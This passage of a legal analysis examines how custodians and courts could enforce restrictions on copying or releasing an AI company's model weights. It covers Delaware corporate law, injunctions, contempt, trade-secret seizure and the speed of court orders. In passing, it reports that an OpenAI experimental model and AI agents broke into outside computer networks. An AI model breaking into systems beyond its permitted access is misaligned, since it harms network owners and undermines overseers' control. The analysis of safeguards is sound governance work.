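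A stockholder of a public benefit corporation might instead claim that the directors neglected its public purpose. Section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, allows this claim only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. For a private company worth $500 billion, 2% would be about $10 billion of stock, but if the same company were listed, $2 million would be enough.

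The foundation's single share would not meet either threshold. But section 367 covers only suits to enforce the balance between profit, the public purpose and the people the company affects, so the foundation should be able to enforce its class vote without meeting either one. That is a good reason to write custody into the charter as a specific rule rather than rely on a general statement of purpose.

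Plaintiffs who own enough stock to sue would still probably lose a claim that the directors balanced competing interests badly. Under section 365, directors satisfy their duties if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and make a choice that some sensible person could approve. A board that read a careful memo and concluded that custody was keeping a useful medical model from patients would very likely meet that standard.

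Under the same section, directors do not owe a person a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A company's charter could therefore commit it to protecting humanity from dangerous AI, but people could not sue over that commitment unless they owned enough stock.

The leadership could further reduce the number of stockholders able to sue by moving the company to Texas. A 2025 law lets listed Texas companies bar derivative suits by stockholders who own less than a chosen percentage, up to 3%. At that maximum, plaintiffs would need $15 billion of stock in the $500 billion company. Tesla, which had moved to Texas from Delaware, adopted the 3% maximum soon after the law passed. The Texas threshold can also block a claim that the chief executive stole the weights, whereas Delaware's section 367 applies only to claims about the directors' duty to balance competing interests.

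An arbitration clause would send disputes to a private arbitrator, often confidentially and one stockholder at a time. Delaware does not let a charter or bylaw bar claims about a company's internal affairs from its courts, but stockholders can agree to arbitrate in a separate contract. In September 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that a mandatory arbitration clause would not stop it from clearing a company's public offering, so state law is now the main limit. Custodians could accept arbitration for fee disputes, but their agreement should let them go directly to court if someone is about to copy the weights.

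### Who speaks for the company, and who pays

If the custodians sue the company, the leaders who broke the agreement will usually choose its lawyers and decide whether to settle. But those lawyers represent the company, not the chief executive, and professional rules generally require them to report a serious legal violation to the board if nobody lower down will fix it. That helps when the chief executive has hidden the copy from the directors, but not when the directors ordered it.

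Hollinger International could sue Conrad Black because its independent directors were still in office. A charter could make a similar suit possible by giving a committee of independent directors its own lawyers, its own budget and control over any lawsuit about custody. The board should need the foundation's consent to dissolve the committee.

The other difficulty is money, since each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. Companies commonly pay their executives' legal bills during a case, but custodians would have no such help unless their agreement provided it. A hard-fought case can easily cost several million dollars, far more than a custodian paid $400,000 a year can risk. A promise to reimburse custodians if they won would come too late to fund the case, so the company should promise to advance their costs. Leaders who have already broken one promise may also refuse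 to advance the money, so the company should deposit perhaps $20 million with the escrow holder at the start. To discourage petty lawsuits, the holder could require an outside lawyer's opinion that each claim has a reasonable basis.

### Attorneys general and the Hershey Trust

An attorney general can sue to protect charitable property without having lost anything personally. The example company is not a charity, so this power would not cover its weights, but it could cover a custody share held by a charitable trust. A case involving a chocolate company suggests how an attorney general might use this power.

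The Hershey Trust supported a Pennsylvania school for disadvantaged children and controlled about 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods. In July 2002, news broke that the trustees were looking for a buyer for Hershey Foods. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock, and the trustees wanted to spread the risk. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to stop them because a sale could hurt the town where Hershey employed thousands of people. Judge Warren Morgan granted an injunction on September 4. The trustees voted to abandon the sale on September 17, and an appeals court upheld the injunction the next day.

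The trustees were not stealing anything and had a respectable financial reason to sell. A court still stopped them from giving up control that the trust document apparently let them sell, which is encouraging for custody. But Fisher was running for governor and defending local jobs, while the trust existed for the school's children, who might have been better off with a more diversified fund. An attorney general could just as easily press the trustees of a custody share to approve a risky use of a model because refusing would threaten jobs.

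Attorneys general can also decline to act, or lack the right powers. In August 2026, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to OpenAI after one of its experimental models broke into outside computer networks. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had negotiated OpenAI's governance terms, did not sign, though they may have preferred to act separately. Many of the officials who wanted to pressure OpenAI therefore lacked the special powers those two states had secured.

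### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the fullest test so far of whether a founder can enforce an AI company's early promises. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Musk gave about $38 million to OpenAI, which he and others had founded as a nonprofit in December 2015. The founders agreed that a foundation would own the technology, which would be "used for the good of the world". In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Musk sued in August 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he claimed to have given the money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source.

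Musk had left the board in 2018, so any standing had to come from the donations. A March 2025 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) lists California's attorney general as a defendant because he had not yet responded to the plaintiffs' efforts to have him join them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless provisionally accepted Musk's standing, and explained why in January 2026. California once let only the attorney general enforce a charitable trust. In *Holt* (1964), the state supreme court extended that right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees, partly because relying on the attorney general alone was impractical. A California court later let a donor sue UCLA for failing to fill a professorship on the agreed terms. The American Law Institute's current summary of trust law also lists the person who created the trust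 as someone who may sue.

OpenAI replied that Musk had given much of the money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own the money that donors place in them. The judge rejected that argument too.

Musk failed to stop OpenAI from restructuring while the case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused a preliminary injunction in March 2025 because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up". If there was a trust, she wrote, the balance of equities "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025). She also agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes irreparable harm. Local News Matters reported that she offered to hold a fast trial in fall 2025, but the trial did not begin until spring 2026, months after OpenAI had completed its restructuring.

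On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The unanimous verdict was only advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). A win for Musk could have sent up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (Michigan Public, 2026). He had also asked the court to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to dismantle the for-profit company.

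The deadline was three years, so the jury had to decide whether Musk's claims arose before August 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* describes each side's timeline. Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until a 2023 Microsoft investment removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit company in 2019. Musk had written in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets.

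The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and the rulings on standing concern gifts to a charity under California law. Buying stock in a for-profit company is not such a gift. A philanthropist who funded the foundation on condition that it never give up custody of the weights might have a similar claim, if the terms of the gift were clearer than Musk's.

Custodians should worry more about the deadline for suing. The leadership could weaken custody through a series of small, partly public changes, then argue that the time limit began to run with the first. Delaware ordinarily allows three years to bring a contract claim, but the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 can agree on a period of up to 20 years. The custody agreement should set a longer period under this rule.

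Musk also benefited from evidence that few plaintiffs have when they sue. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private files that it would "be wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]". The notes came out because the lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over documents. Custodians could obtain documents the same way, but only after they knew enough to file a plausible claim.

### What a listed company must disclose

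Federal securities rules would require a listed company to disclose some attacks on custody. The company reports many important events on Form 8-K, a short public filing with the SEC. It must also warn its other stockholders when a controlling stockholder plans to approve a change by written consent, which means signing a document instead of voting at a meeting.

| Change at a listed company | Disclosure | Timing |
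|---|---|---|
| The board amends the bylaws | Form 8-K | Within four business days afterward |
| Stockholders vote on a charter amendment at a meeting | Proxy statement | Before the meeting |
| A controlling stockholder approves the amendment by written consent | Information statement | At least 20 days before it takes effect |
| The company ends a material custody contract early | Form 8-K | Within four business days afterward |
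| The custody contract expires on its planned date | Usually none | |
| The board replaces a custodian who is not a director or senior executive | Usually none | |
| The chief executive secretly copies the weights | Possibly Form 8-K, as a cybersecurity incident | Within four business days after the company decides it is material |

The information statement is the most useful of these because it gives the foundation almost three weeks to get to court before the change takes effect. An 8-K may arrive after a new bylaw has let the leadership take the weights. The rule on cybersecurity incidents covers "unauthorized" events, so it has the usual gap for chief executives, who can authorize their own access. The company also decides whether the incident is material.

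A private company files none of these reports. If its stockholders act by written consent, Delaware law requires prompt notice to those who did not sign, but the notice can come after the change. A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years. The Delaware Code allows the charter to require that these reports be more frequent and that they be public. The example company's charter could require an annual count of all copies of the weights, the requests to use them and the custodians' refusals. A chief executive could lie in such a report, but would need help from the people who prepared it.

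### Employees who report a breach

Employees would probably learn of a secret copy before outsiders, because somebody has to make it. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, but a broken custody promise would qualify only if the company had also misled investors. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, which might not include the engineer who ran the backups. Those who are covered may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is illegal, so it would give little protection to an engineer who revealed that the board was about to end custody lawfully.

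These laws also don't clearly protect an employee who calls a custodian or another outsider who is not an official. OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the fall of 2026 shows how such a call could lead to a dispute. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company's October 1 statement that the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

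ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

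*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It also reports that the researchers denied ever sharing confidential information outside the company. The public evidence does not show who is right, and deleted messages would make either account hard to check. A company that guards valuable weights has good reason to worry about staff who send messages it cannot review, but an employee trying to warn a custodian about a secret copy might use disappearing messages precisely because the company cannot review them.

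The case drew political attention, which may discourage retaliation but can't reverse it. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that in August, two months before the dismissals, Republican attorneys general demanded that OpenAI take no action against staff for protected whistleblowing. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the break-in. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left those warnings out when it answered an earlier letter in August. A letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige a company to answer.

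A custody agreement can give employees protection that these laws do not. It should let any employee report a suspected breach to the custodians' lawyer, and require the company to write that exception into every employee's confidentiality terms. It should also make employees intended beneficiaries, so that an engineer who lost her job for reporting could sue under the agreement herself. She would still be without a salary during the case, unless the escrow holder could pay her from the custodians' legal fund.

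## What a court could order

When a custodian or foundation learns of a threat to custody, the order it asks a court for depends largely on whether the weights are still locked. If they are, a judge can order that they stay locked. If the leadership has already made a copy, a judge can forbid people to use it and punish them if they do, but nobody can be certain of getting it back.

### Declaring an act void or voidable

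A declaration is a ruling on the parties' rights, and does not itself require anyone to do anything. If the example company's board ended custody without the custody share's vote, which the charter requires, the foundation could ask the Court of Chancery to declare the board's resolution invalid. The foundation's evidence would mostly be the charter and the minutes.

If the resolution was void, it never had any effect, and the foundation's delay in suing could not make it valid. But under the test from the *Moelis* appeal, the resolution is only voidable unless the foundation can explain why the company had no lawful way to reach the same result. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, Laster (2026) traces that test to *Nevins v. Bryan*, in which a company called a meeting to elect directors on two days' notice instead of the ten its bylaws required. The company could have given ten days'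 notice, so the election was voidable rather than void.

Under that reasoning, a judge might well find the resolution voidable, because the example company could have ended the arrangement lawfully by winning the foundation's vote. The leadership could then act on the resolution until a court set it aside. The foundation's best reply is that the Delaware Supreme Court still treats some acts "specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" as void. The charter should therefore state that the board has no power to release the weights without the required approvals, instead of only describing a procedure for getting those approvals. Writing in the custody contract that any breach "shall be void" would probably add little, because, as Laster notes, the legislature abolished incurable voidness under contracts in 2025.

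A declaration would help an escrow holder who did not know whose instructions to follow. It would do much less about a copy of the weights that already exists, because the copy would still run even if the instruction to make it was void.

### Emergency and preliminary orders

*Chancery Rejects TRO Request to Enjoin Defamatory Statements* (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, 2018) lists three things an applicant must show to get a temporary restraining order in Delaware: a colorable claim, meaning one with some plausible legal basis; a likelihood of imminent, irreparable harm; and greater hardship if the judge refuses the order than if the judge grants it. As evidence, a custodian might offer a sworn statement from the engineer who was told to copy the weights, or a log of an attempt to decrypt them. The order would bar the company from copying the weights, moving them or putting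 them to new uses until a hearing.

Applicants often fail to show irreparable harm. In 2018, CBS and its independent directors sought an order against CBS's controlling stockholder, National Amusements, which they accused of forcing a merger with Viacom. The directors hoped to issue a share dividend that would dilute National Amusements' votes. Their complaint alleged that National Amusements and the Redstone family had breached their duties as controllers (Delaware Court of Chancery, *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al*, 2018). Chancellor Bouchard found the claim colorable but refused the order (Leisinger, *CBS not entitled to halt controlling shareholder's efforts to force Viacom merger*, 2018). CBS had not shown that the court would be unable to give full relief later, and precedent also let a controller act early to protect its control.

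Custodians have a better argument for irreparable harm than CBS had. A court can reinstate directors or cancel a share issue after a trial, but it cannot make a copied file secret again. The harm must ordinarily fall on the party seeking the order, so the custodians should stress the loss of their own veto and raise the danger to the public when the court compares hardships. The custody agreement should also state that unauthorized copying causes irreparable harm. Delaware judges often give such clauses weight but are not bound by them.

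To get a preliminary injunction, custodians must show a reasonable probability of winning at trial, irreparable harm without the injunction, and a balance of hardships in their favor. Both sides have usually exchanged documents and questioned witnesses before the judge decides. The unsettled law on board authority could hurt custodians most at this stage, because a judge who was certain that the chief executive broke the agreement might still be unsure that section 141(a) allowed the company to make it. Similar uncertainty led a court to deny Musk a preliminary injunction against OpenAI.

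Delaware judges will more readily order a company to leave the weights alone than to hand over or delete a copy. An order to hand over or delete a copy generally requires undisputed facts or a trial.

Courts also normally make the applicant post security in case the order turns out to be wrong. If the company showed that a delayed launch cost it $10 million a day, the security for a 30-day order could be $300 million, fifteen times the custodians' $20 million legal fund. The judge can set a much lower figure, and would be more likely to if the company had agreed to one in the contract.

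### Disputes over who holds office

Sometimes a custody dispute depends on who validly sits on the board. Section 225 of the Delaware corporation law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets a stockholder, a director or an officer whose position is in dispute ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds office. While the case is pending, the judge can issue a status quo order, which typically stops the people in charge from taking unusual steps. If the chief executive's allies claimed to have voted out the directors who supported custody, such an order could bar the new board from moving the weights or changing the custodians. The two sides often agree on the order's terms. If they can't, the judge weighs much the same factors as for a restraining order.

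Section 225 covers directors and officers, and a custodian is neither. Carol, the custodian whom the leadership dismissed in the earlier example, would have to sue under her contract. The company could make its custodians officers so that they could use Section 225, but officers usually answer to the board, and custodians are meant to be independent of it.

Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Genger v. TR Investors, LLC, et al*, Jacobs (2011) explained that a judge in a section 225 case can decide who the directors are, but cannot undo a transaction or award damages. That takes a separate lawsuit against the people involved. A judge could therefore find that the new directors had never held office, yet be unable to do anything in that case about a copy of the weights they had ordered.

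### Holding the company to its promise

An order of specific performance would give custodians most of what they want, because it would finally require the company to follow the three-of-five rule for as long as the agreement lasts. A Delaware court requires clear and convincing evidence that the contract is valid and that the applicant is ready to carry out its own side. Money must also be an inadequate substitute, and the order must not cause more hardship than it prevents.

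The custodians' fees are small compared with the harm the custodians exist to prevent, which should show that money would be an inadequate remedy. To show that they are ready to perform their side of the agreement, the custodians should keep reading and answering the company's requests during the dispute, however badly the company has behaved. Otherwise the leadership could say that the custodians abandoned the agreement first.

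Judges dislike supervising a long, unfriendly working relationship and are more comfortable enforcing a promise not to do something. The agreement should therefore contain a plain promise not to copy or use the weights without approval, separate from the clauses on how the company and the custodians cooperate. The foundation could also ask for a permanent injunction with similar terms under the charter, which would avoid much of the argument about whether the contract was valid.

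### Contempt and receivers

A judge can punish contempt of a clear order with fines, or with jail until the person complies. The *Genger* case shows the strength and limits of this power. Arie Genger, who founded the fertilizer and chemical maker Trans-Resources, was fighting a group of investors for control of its board. On August 29, 2008, the Court of Chancery approved an order that barred both sides, along with their officers, directors and agents, from "tampering with, destroying or in any way disposing of" company records, as quoted in Slaw's *Data Preservation Order Applied to Unallocated Space* (2010).

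At about 1 a.m. on September 8, an employee acting on Genger's instructions ran a program that overwrote the empty space on his computer, from which an expert might have recovered deleted files. Two days later the employee did the same to a company server. The investors learned of this weeks later, when they could not find eight documents that should have been there. The files were never recovered. The court held Genger in contempt, made him prove his side of the case to a higher standard, and awarded the investors $750,000 in legal fees. He later agreed to pay another $3.2 million.

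Genger argued that the order never mentioned empty disk space. He lost because he had deliberately destroyed records, but the Delaware Supreme Court advised parties to settle such technical questions before a judge signs the order. An order about weights should therefore name backups, partial copies, decryption keys and models made from the original weights.

The order should also name the executives, who are more likely to fear jail than a fine the stockholders would pay. In election disputes, the Delaware Code's *§ 227. Powers of Court in elections of directors* caps the penalty on a disobedient corporation at $5,000, which is trivial compared with the $500 million gain in the example. But it also lets the court punish officers and directors personally.

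If the company itself refuses to obey a Delaware court, the Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of its property. Disobedience alone is enough under section 322, in the Delaware Code's *Suits Against Corporations, Directors, Officers or Stockholders*. Title to the company's property then passes to the receiver automatically under section 292 of the Code. Pileggi's *appointment of receiver* describes a 2012 case in which the court appointed a receiver for a company that had ignored an order to open its books.

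If the company has reincorporated in another state, the court can give the receiver only the assets in Delaware, and an AI company's data centers are probably elsewhere. That gives the foundation another reason to vote against reincorporating.

Delaware courts have a related power for deadlocked boards. The Delaware Code's *§ 226. Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock* (2021) lets a stockholder ask the court to appoint a manager, whom the statute also calls a custodian. Under the statute, this manager has a receiver's powers but must normally keep the business running. In 2015, the court appointed one in the *Shawe & Elting* dispute between the two owners of a translation company and required a progress report every thirty days, according to an opinion from Delaware Courts.

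A judge would hesitate to put a receiver in charge of a $500 billion company because of one disputed copy of the weights. A court would more plausibly appoint a receiver with power over only the weights and the approval system. The order should also require that receiver to follow the three-of-five rule, because otherwise one person would have sole control of the model.

### Seizing the weights without warning

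Every order so far gives the other side a chance to hide a copy first, unless the judge agrees to hear the applicant alone. Even then, the order relies on the other side to obey. Federal trade secret law offers something stronger. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, a judge can send officers to seize a stolen secret before its holder knows about the case. The applicant must own the secret and must show, from specific facts, that:

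- an ordinary order would fail because the holder would evade it
- the holder probably took the secret by improper means, or conspired to, and actually possesses it
- the holder would destroy, move or hide it if warned
- the harm of refusing outweighs the harm to the holder's legitimate interests, and substantially outweighs any harm to third parties.

The applicant must also describe what the officers should take, give its location as far as is reasonable, and not publicize the request. The court keeps the seized material disconnected from any network until a hearing, which must take place within seven days. If the seizure was wrongful, the applicant can owe damages.

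Judges rarely grant ex parte seizure orders. Five Minute Law's *Ex Parte Seizure Orders Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) reported that most federal courts asked for one in the law's first year thought an ordinary restraining order would be enough. In one early request, a ferry company accused its former chief executive of hijacking its negotiations with a casino in the Bahamas. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) advises applicants to stress the defendant's computer skills and ability to hide or spread data quickly. These should not be hard to show when the defendant runs an AI company.

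Seizure could work well against a drive in an executive's house, but it would work badly against a copy in a rented data center, because the cloud provider has the machines and removing them could cut off other customers. Seizure also would not help the foundation in the example, because the company owns the weights.

### Who owns the weights

Theft means taking something without its owner's consent, and a company ordinarily consents through its board. Leaders who break a custody rule may therefore not be committing theft.

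| What happens | If the company owns the weights | If a trust owns the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive secretly takes a copy for a private venture | Probably theft from the company | Probably theft from the trust |
| The board approves a copy for the company's own use after the custodians refuse | Breach of custody, but probably not theft | Breach of the license, and probably misuse of the trust's secret |
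| The board lets the chief executive keep a personal copy | Breach of custody, and perhaps of the directors' duties; theft is doubtful | Possibly theft, since the board cannot consent for the trust |

The federal crime of trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the accused meant to benefit someone other than the owner. A chief executive who copied the company's weights to make the company richer would lack that intent. Prosecutors do not need the board's permission to bring a case, and the US Attorney General can also ask for a civil injunction under section 1836. But if the directors testified that they had approved the copy, either case would probably fail.

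Computer crime law has a similar gap. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer authorized to use a license plate database did not break the federal hacking law by searching it in return for money. An executive with valid credentials could rely on that ruling, but the argument would be much weaker if the approval system had locked the executive out and someone had to bypass it. Criminal law may therefore give more support to a custody rule backed by a technical barrier than to the same rule if it exists only on paper.

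A trust that owned the weights could also claim the company's unjust gain, $500 million in the example, instead of the custodians' lost fees. If the misuse was willful and malicious, a court could award up to twice that amount on top, for a total of up to $1.5 billion. Damages on that scale might deter a board. However, section 1836 lets a judge, in exceptional circumstances, allow the use to continue in return for a royalty. A company with millions of customers depending on the copied model would surely ask for that.

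### Copies that nobody can find

A judge can order the company's leadership to delete every copy of a model's weights and swear that they have done so. The judge can also appoint an expert to search the company's machines, and can have any copy the expert finds destroyed. The search may still miss a copy stored elsewhere, because a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

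Genger's opponents discovered what he had done because documents were missing. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing. The best evidence is likely to be a log of the copying, which the people who made the copy have a strong reason to delete. A judge can count the deletion against them, as the court did with Genger's files. The custodians may then win the case without learning where the copy is.

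Once someone has decrypted and copied the weights, no remedy can reliably recover every copy. A declaration or an award of damages leaves the copies in place, a receiver gets title to a file that someone else may also have, and seizure reaches only the places that the applicant can identify. Orders made before anyone decrypts the weights are far more useful, because the court can still protect the weights while the escrow holder has the key.

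### Orders that reach engineers and cloud providers

An executive acting alone can hide a drive containing the weights, but needs other people to do much with them. Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, provided they have actual notice of the order. The Court of Chancery has a similar rule.

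Notifying employees of the order therefore matters a great deal. An engineer who refuses to copy the weights before the order is issued risks losing a job. Once notified, the engineer would risk contempt by copying them, and can give the chief executive that reason for refusing. The custodians should ask the judge to make the company send the order to everyone who can access the weights, rather than rely on the leadership to pass it on.

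A cloud provider would probably be acting in concert with the company if it knowingly set up new servers for the forbidden copy, but probably not if it only went on renting out machines without knowing what ran on them. The custodians can reduce the doubt by notifying the provider and identifying the account, or by making the provider a party to the lawsuit. The rule does not cover someone who acts independently, such as a foreign buyer who got the weights before the order, and an American judge may have no practical way to punish that buyer.

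An order that binds third parties is a serious obstacle to large-scale use of the weights but a weak one to small-scale use. Running thousands of copies, or training a successor from the weights, takes a data center, whose staff and suppliers a court can usually find. A single copy might run on one server with eight high-end chips, which an executive could own privately, and one copy of a very capable model may be enough to do harm.

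Courts have also ordered outsiders to use their technical control over other people's digital property. Some of the assets stolen from the crypto service Wormhole in 2022 ended up in software run by another platform, Oasis. CoinDesk's *Oasis Exploits Its Own Wallet Software to Seize Crypto* (2023) reported that the High Court of England and Wales had ordered Oasis to reclaim them. Oasis said in a statement published by Blockworks that it had complied by using its "multisig", a control that requires approval from several key holders, and had handed the assets to a third party authorized by the court. Recovery was possible because a crypto token has one recorded holder at a time, whereas taking back one copy of a model's weights leaves any other copies in place.

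### When the leadership sues the custodians

The Oasis order also shows a risk to custodians, since a court that can make key holders recover stolen property can make them unlock a model. The example company might argue that the custodians broke the agreement by refusing a request that met its terms, or that the agreement was never valid. Either way, the company would ask the judge to order them to approve the request or surrender their keys.

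Before trial, the custodians should have the advantage, because the company would be asking them to act rather than wait, and no later ruling could reliably secure the weights again once they were unlocked. The company would answer that it was losing money every day and that five custodians could never repay it if they turned out to be wrong. This argument is reasonable, because a judge may treat a loss as irreparable when nobody can pay for it. The judge might look for a compromise, such as a single logged use of the model on the company's approved machines, with no copying.

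After trial, the court's decision would depend mostly on the agreement. If it lets the custodians refuse any request they honestly think unsafe, the company would have to prove dishonesty or total neglect to win. If the agreement contains a checklist and the request meets every item, the custodians would probably lose. The agreement should keep the weights locked until all appeals are over, although a judge could override that in an emergency.

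Ann and Bob are already willing, so the leadership would need only a third approval and could seek an order against Carol. She would face contempt if she refused. A judge can often appoint someone to sign a document for a person who won't, but nobody else can enter a passphrase that only Carol knows, so she could go to jail and still refuse. She could also destroy her key, which might be a crime, but the company could then seek an order against Dev or Eve.

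Choosing three custodians who live abroad would make such orders harder to enforce, and would also make it harder to correct custodians who had sold their votes or stopped reading requests. Anyone who relies on courts to restrain the leadership has to accept that the same courts may sometimes rule for the leadership.

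## How fast courts act compared with a seizure of control

A court order protects the weights only if it takes effect before the leadership has what it wants. To get that far, someone has to detect the breach, file a lawsuit, obtain an order and see people comply with it. The custodians are in time only if

detection + filing + order + compliance < the time the leadership needs.

The leadership may be able to copy the weights faster than any court can act. Writing a one-terabyte model to a drive takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, and just under three hours at 100 megabytes per second. The law can therefore help only if the leadership has to do something slower before it can copy the weights, or still has a lot to do afterward.

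### How quickly a court can make an order

In the fight between CBS and its controlling stockholder, National Amusements, an American court moved about as fast as it can. CBS and its independent directors sued on Monday, May 14, 2018, the day after the directors decided against a merger with Viacom. The Delaware Court of Chancery said it took about two hours to schedule a hearing for Wednesday at 2 p.m.

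About an hour before that hearing, National Amusements told the court that it had just rewritten CBS's bylaws to require the votes of 90% of the directors for a dividend, at two meetings at least twenty business days apart. National Amusements had three of the fourteen directors. The other eleven made up only 79% of the board, so the three could block the dividend meant to dilute National Amusements' votes. Chancellor Bouchard said he had "never seen anything quite like" it (Associated Press, 2018). He froze the dispute overnight to protect his power to decide it, then refused a longer order on Thursday and lifted the freeze. The two sides had settled by the time *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (Kotler and McDonald, 2018) discussed the case that October.

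The court needed only three days, but the controlling stockholder still acted first. The stockholder could change the bylaws by signing a document, while the directors had to call a meeting, which they set for Thursday evening. Bouchard described the underlying issue as who should have the "first-mover" advantage. He let the stockholder keep it, partly because he could strike down an improper bylaw later. If someone copied the weights an hour before a hearing, the judge would have no equivalent remedy.

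Even the CBS timetable would have been too slow for OpenAI's crisis in 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, and OpenAI announced his return late the following Tuesday. If someone had sued on Monday morning and got a hearing as quickly as CBS did, the hearing would have been on Wednesday, after the employees' threat to leave had settled the dispute.

A court may have acted within a day in the case of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In a 2025 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company that he controlled. On September 30, 2025, the minister issued an emergency order to stop this. The next day, Nexperia's chief legal officer, finance chief and operations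 chief went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles such disputes, according to Yicai Global's *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech’s Control of Dutch Unit*.

*Europe's chip crisis* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that the court suspended Zhang that same day. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) dates the suspension to a ruling on October 7, after an emergency hearing. The court probably suspended him provisionally at first and then ruled after hearing both sides. Either way, Zhang was out of office within a week, and an independent administrator controlled nearly all of the votes on Nexperia's shares. It helped that the executives had been considering a lawsuit before the minister acted.

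Anthropic waited longer for an order in its 2026 lawsuit against the US Defense Department. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic sued on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That was 17 days after the company sued and 27 days after Trump's post. The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) delayed the injunction from taking effect for another seven days.

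The plaintiffs in these lawsuits knew immediately what the other side had done or was about to do, so the cases provide little evidence about how long detection takes. By contrast, General Growth's independent managers did not learn of their dismissal for six weeks, and Arie Genger's opponents found out only weeks later that he had wiped his computer. Detecting a secret copy of the weights could easily take longer than the whole court proceeding.

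The CBS directors took one day to file, Nexperia's executives took one day after the minister's order, and Anthropic took ten. Delaware requires plaintiffs to swear to the facts in a complaint like CBS's, so custodians need evidence as well as lawyers. They could save several days by having a law firm draft everything in the complaint except the description of the breach in advance. They should also have an emergency number for weekends, because the leadership chooses when to act. Altman's dismissal and Trump's post both came on a Friday.

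### Arbitrators and bank regulators

Emergency arbitration is not much faster than court. The International Chamber of Commerce normally appoints an emergency arbitrator within two days, and the arbitrator then has up to 15 days to decide. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce allows five days to decide. But an arbitrator cannot jail anyone, and generally cannot bind engineers or cloud providers who never agreed to arbitrate. If the leadership ignored the decision, the custodians would have to go to court anyway. Arbitration might still be useful to a company whose custodians and data centers are in several countries.

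Bank regulators can act much faster than courts. Early on Monday, May 1, 2023, California's banking regulator closed First Republic Bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase in time for First Republic's branches to open that morning. The regulators could move this quickly because they already had the legal power to seize a failing bank without first winning a lawsuit, their examiners knew its finances, and they had spent the weekend collecting bids.

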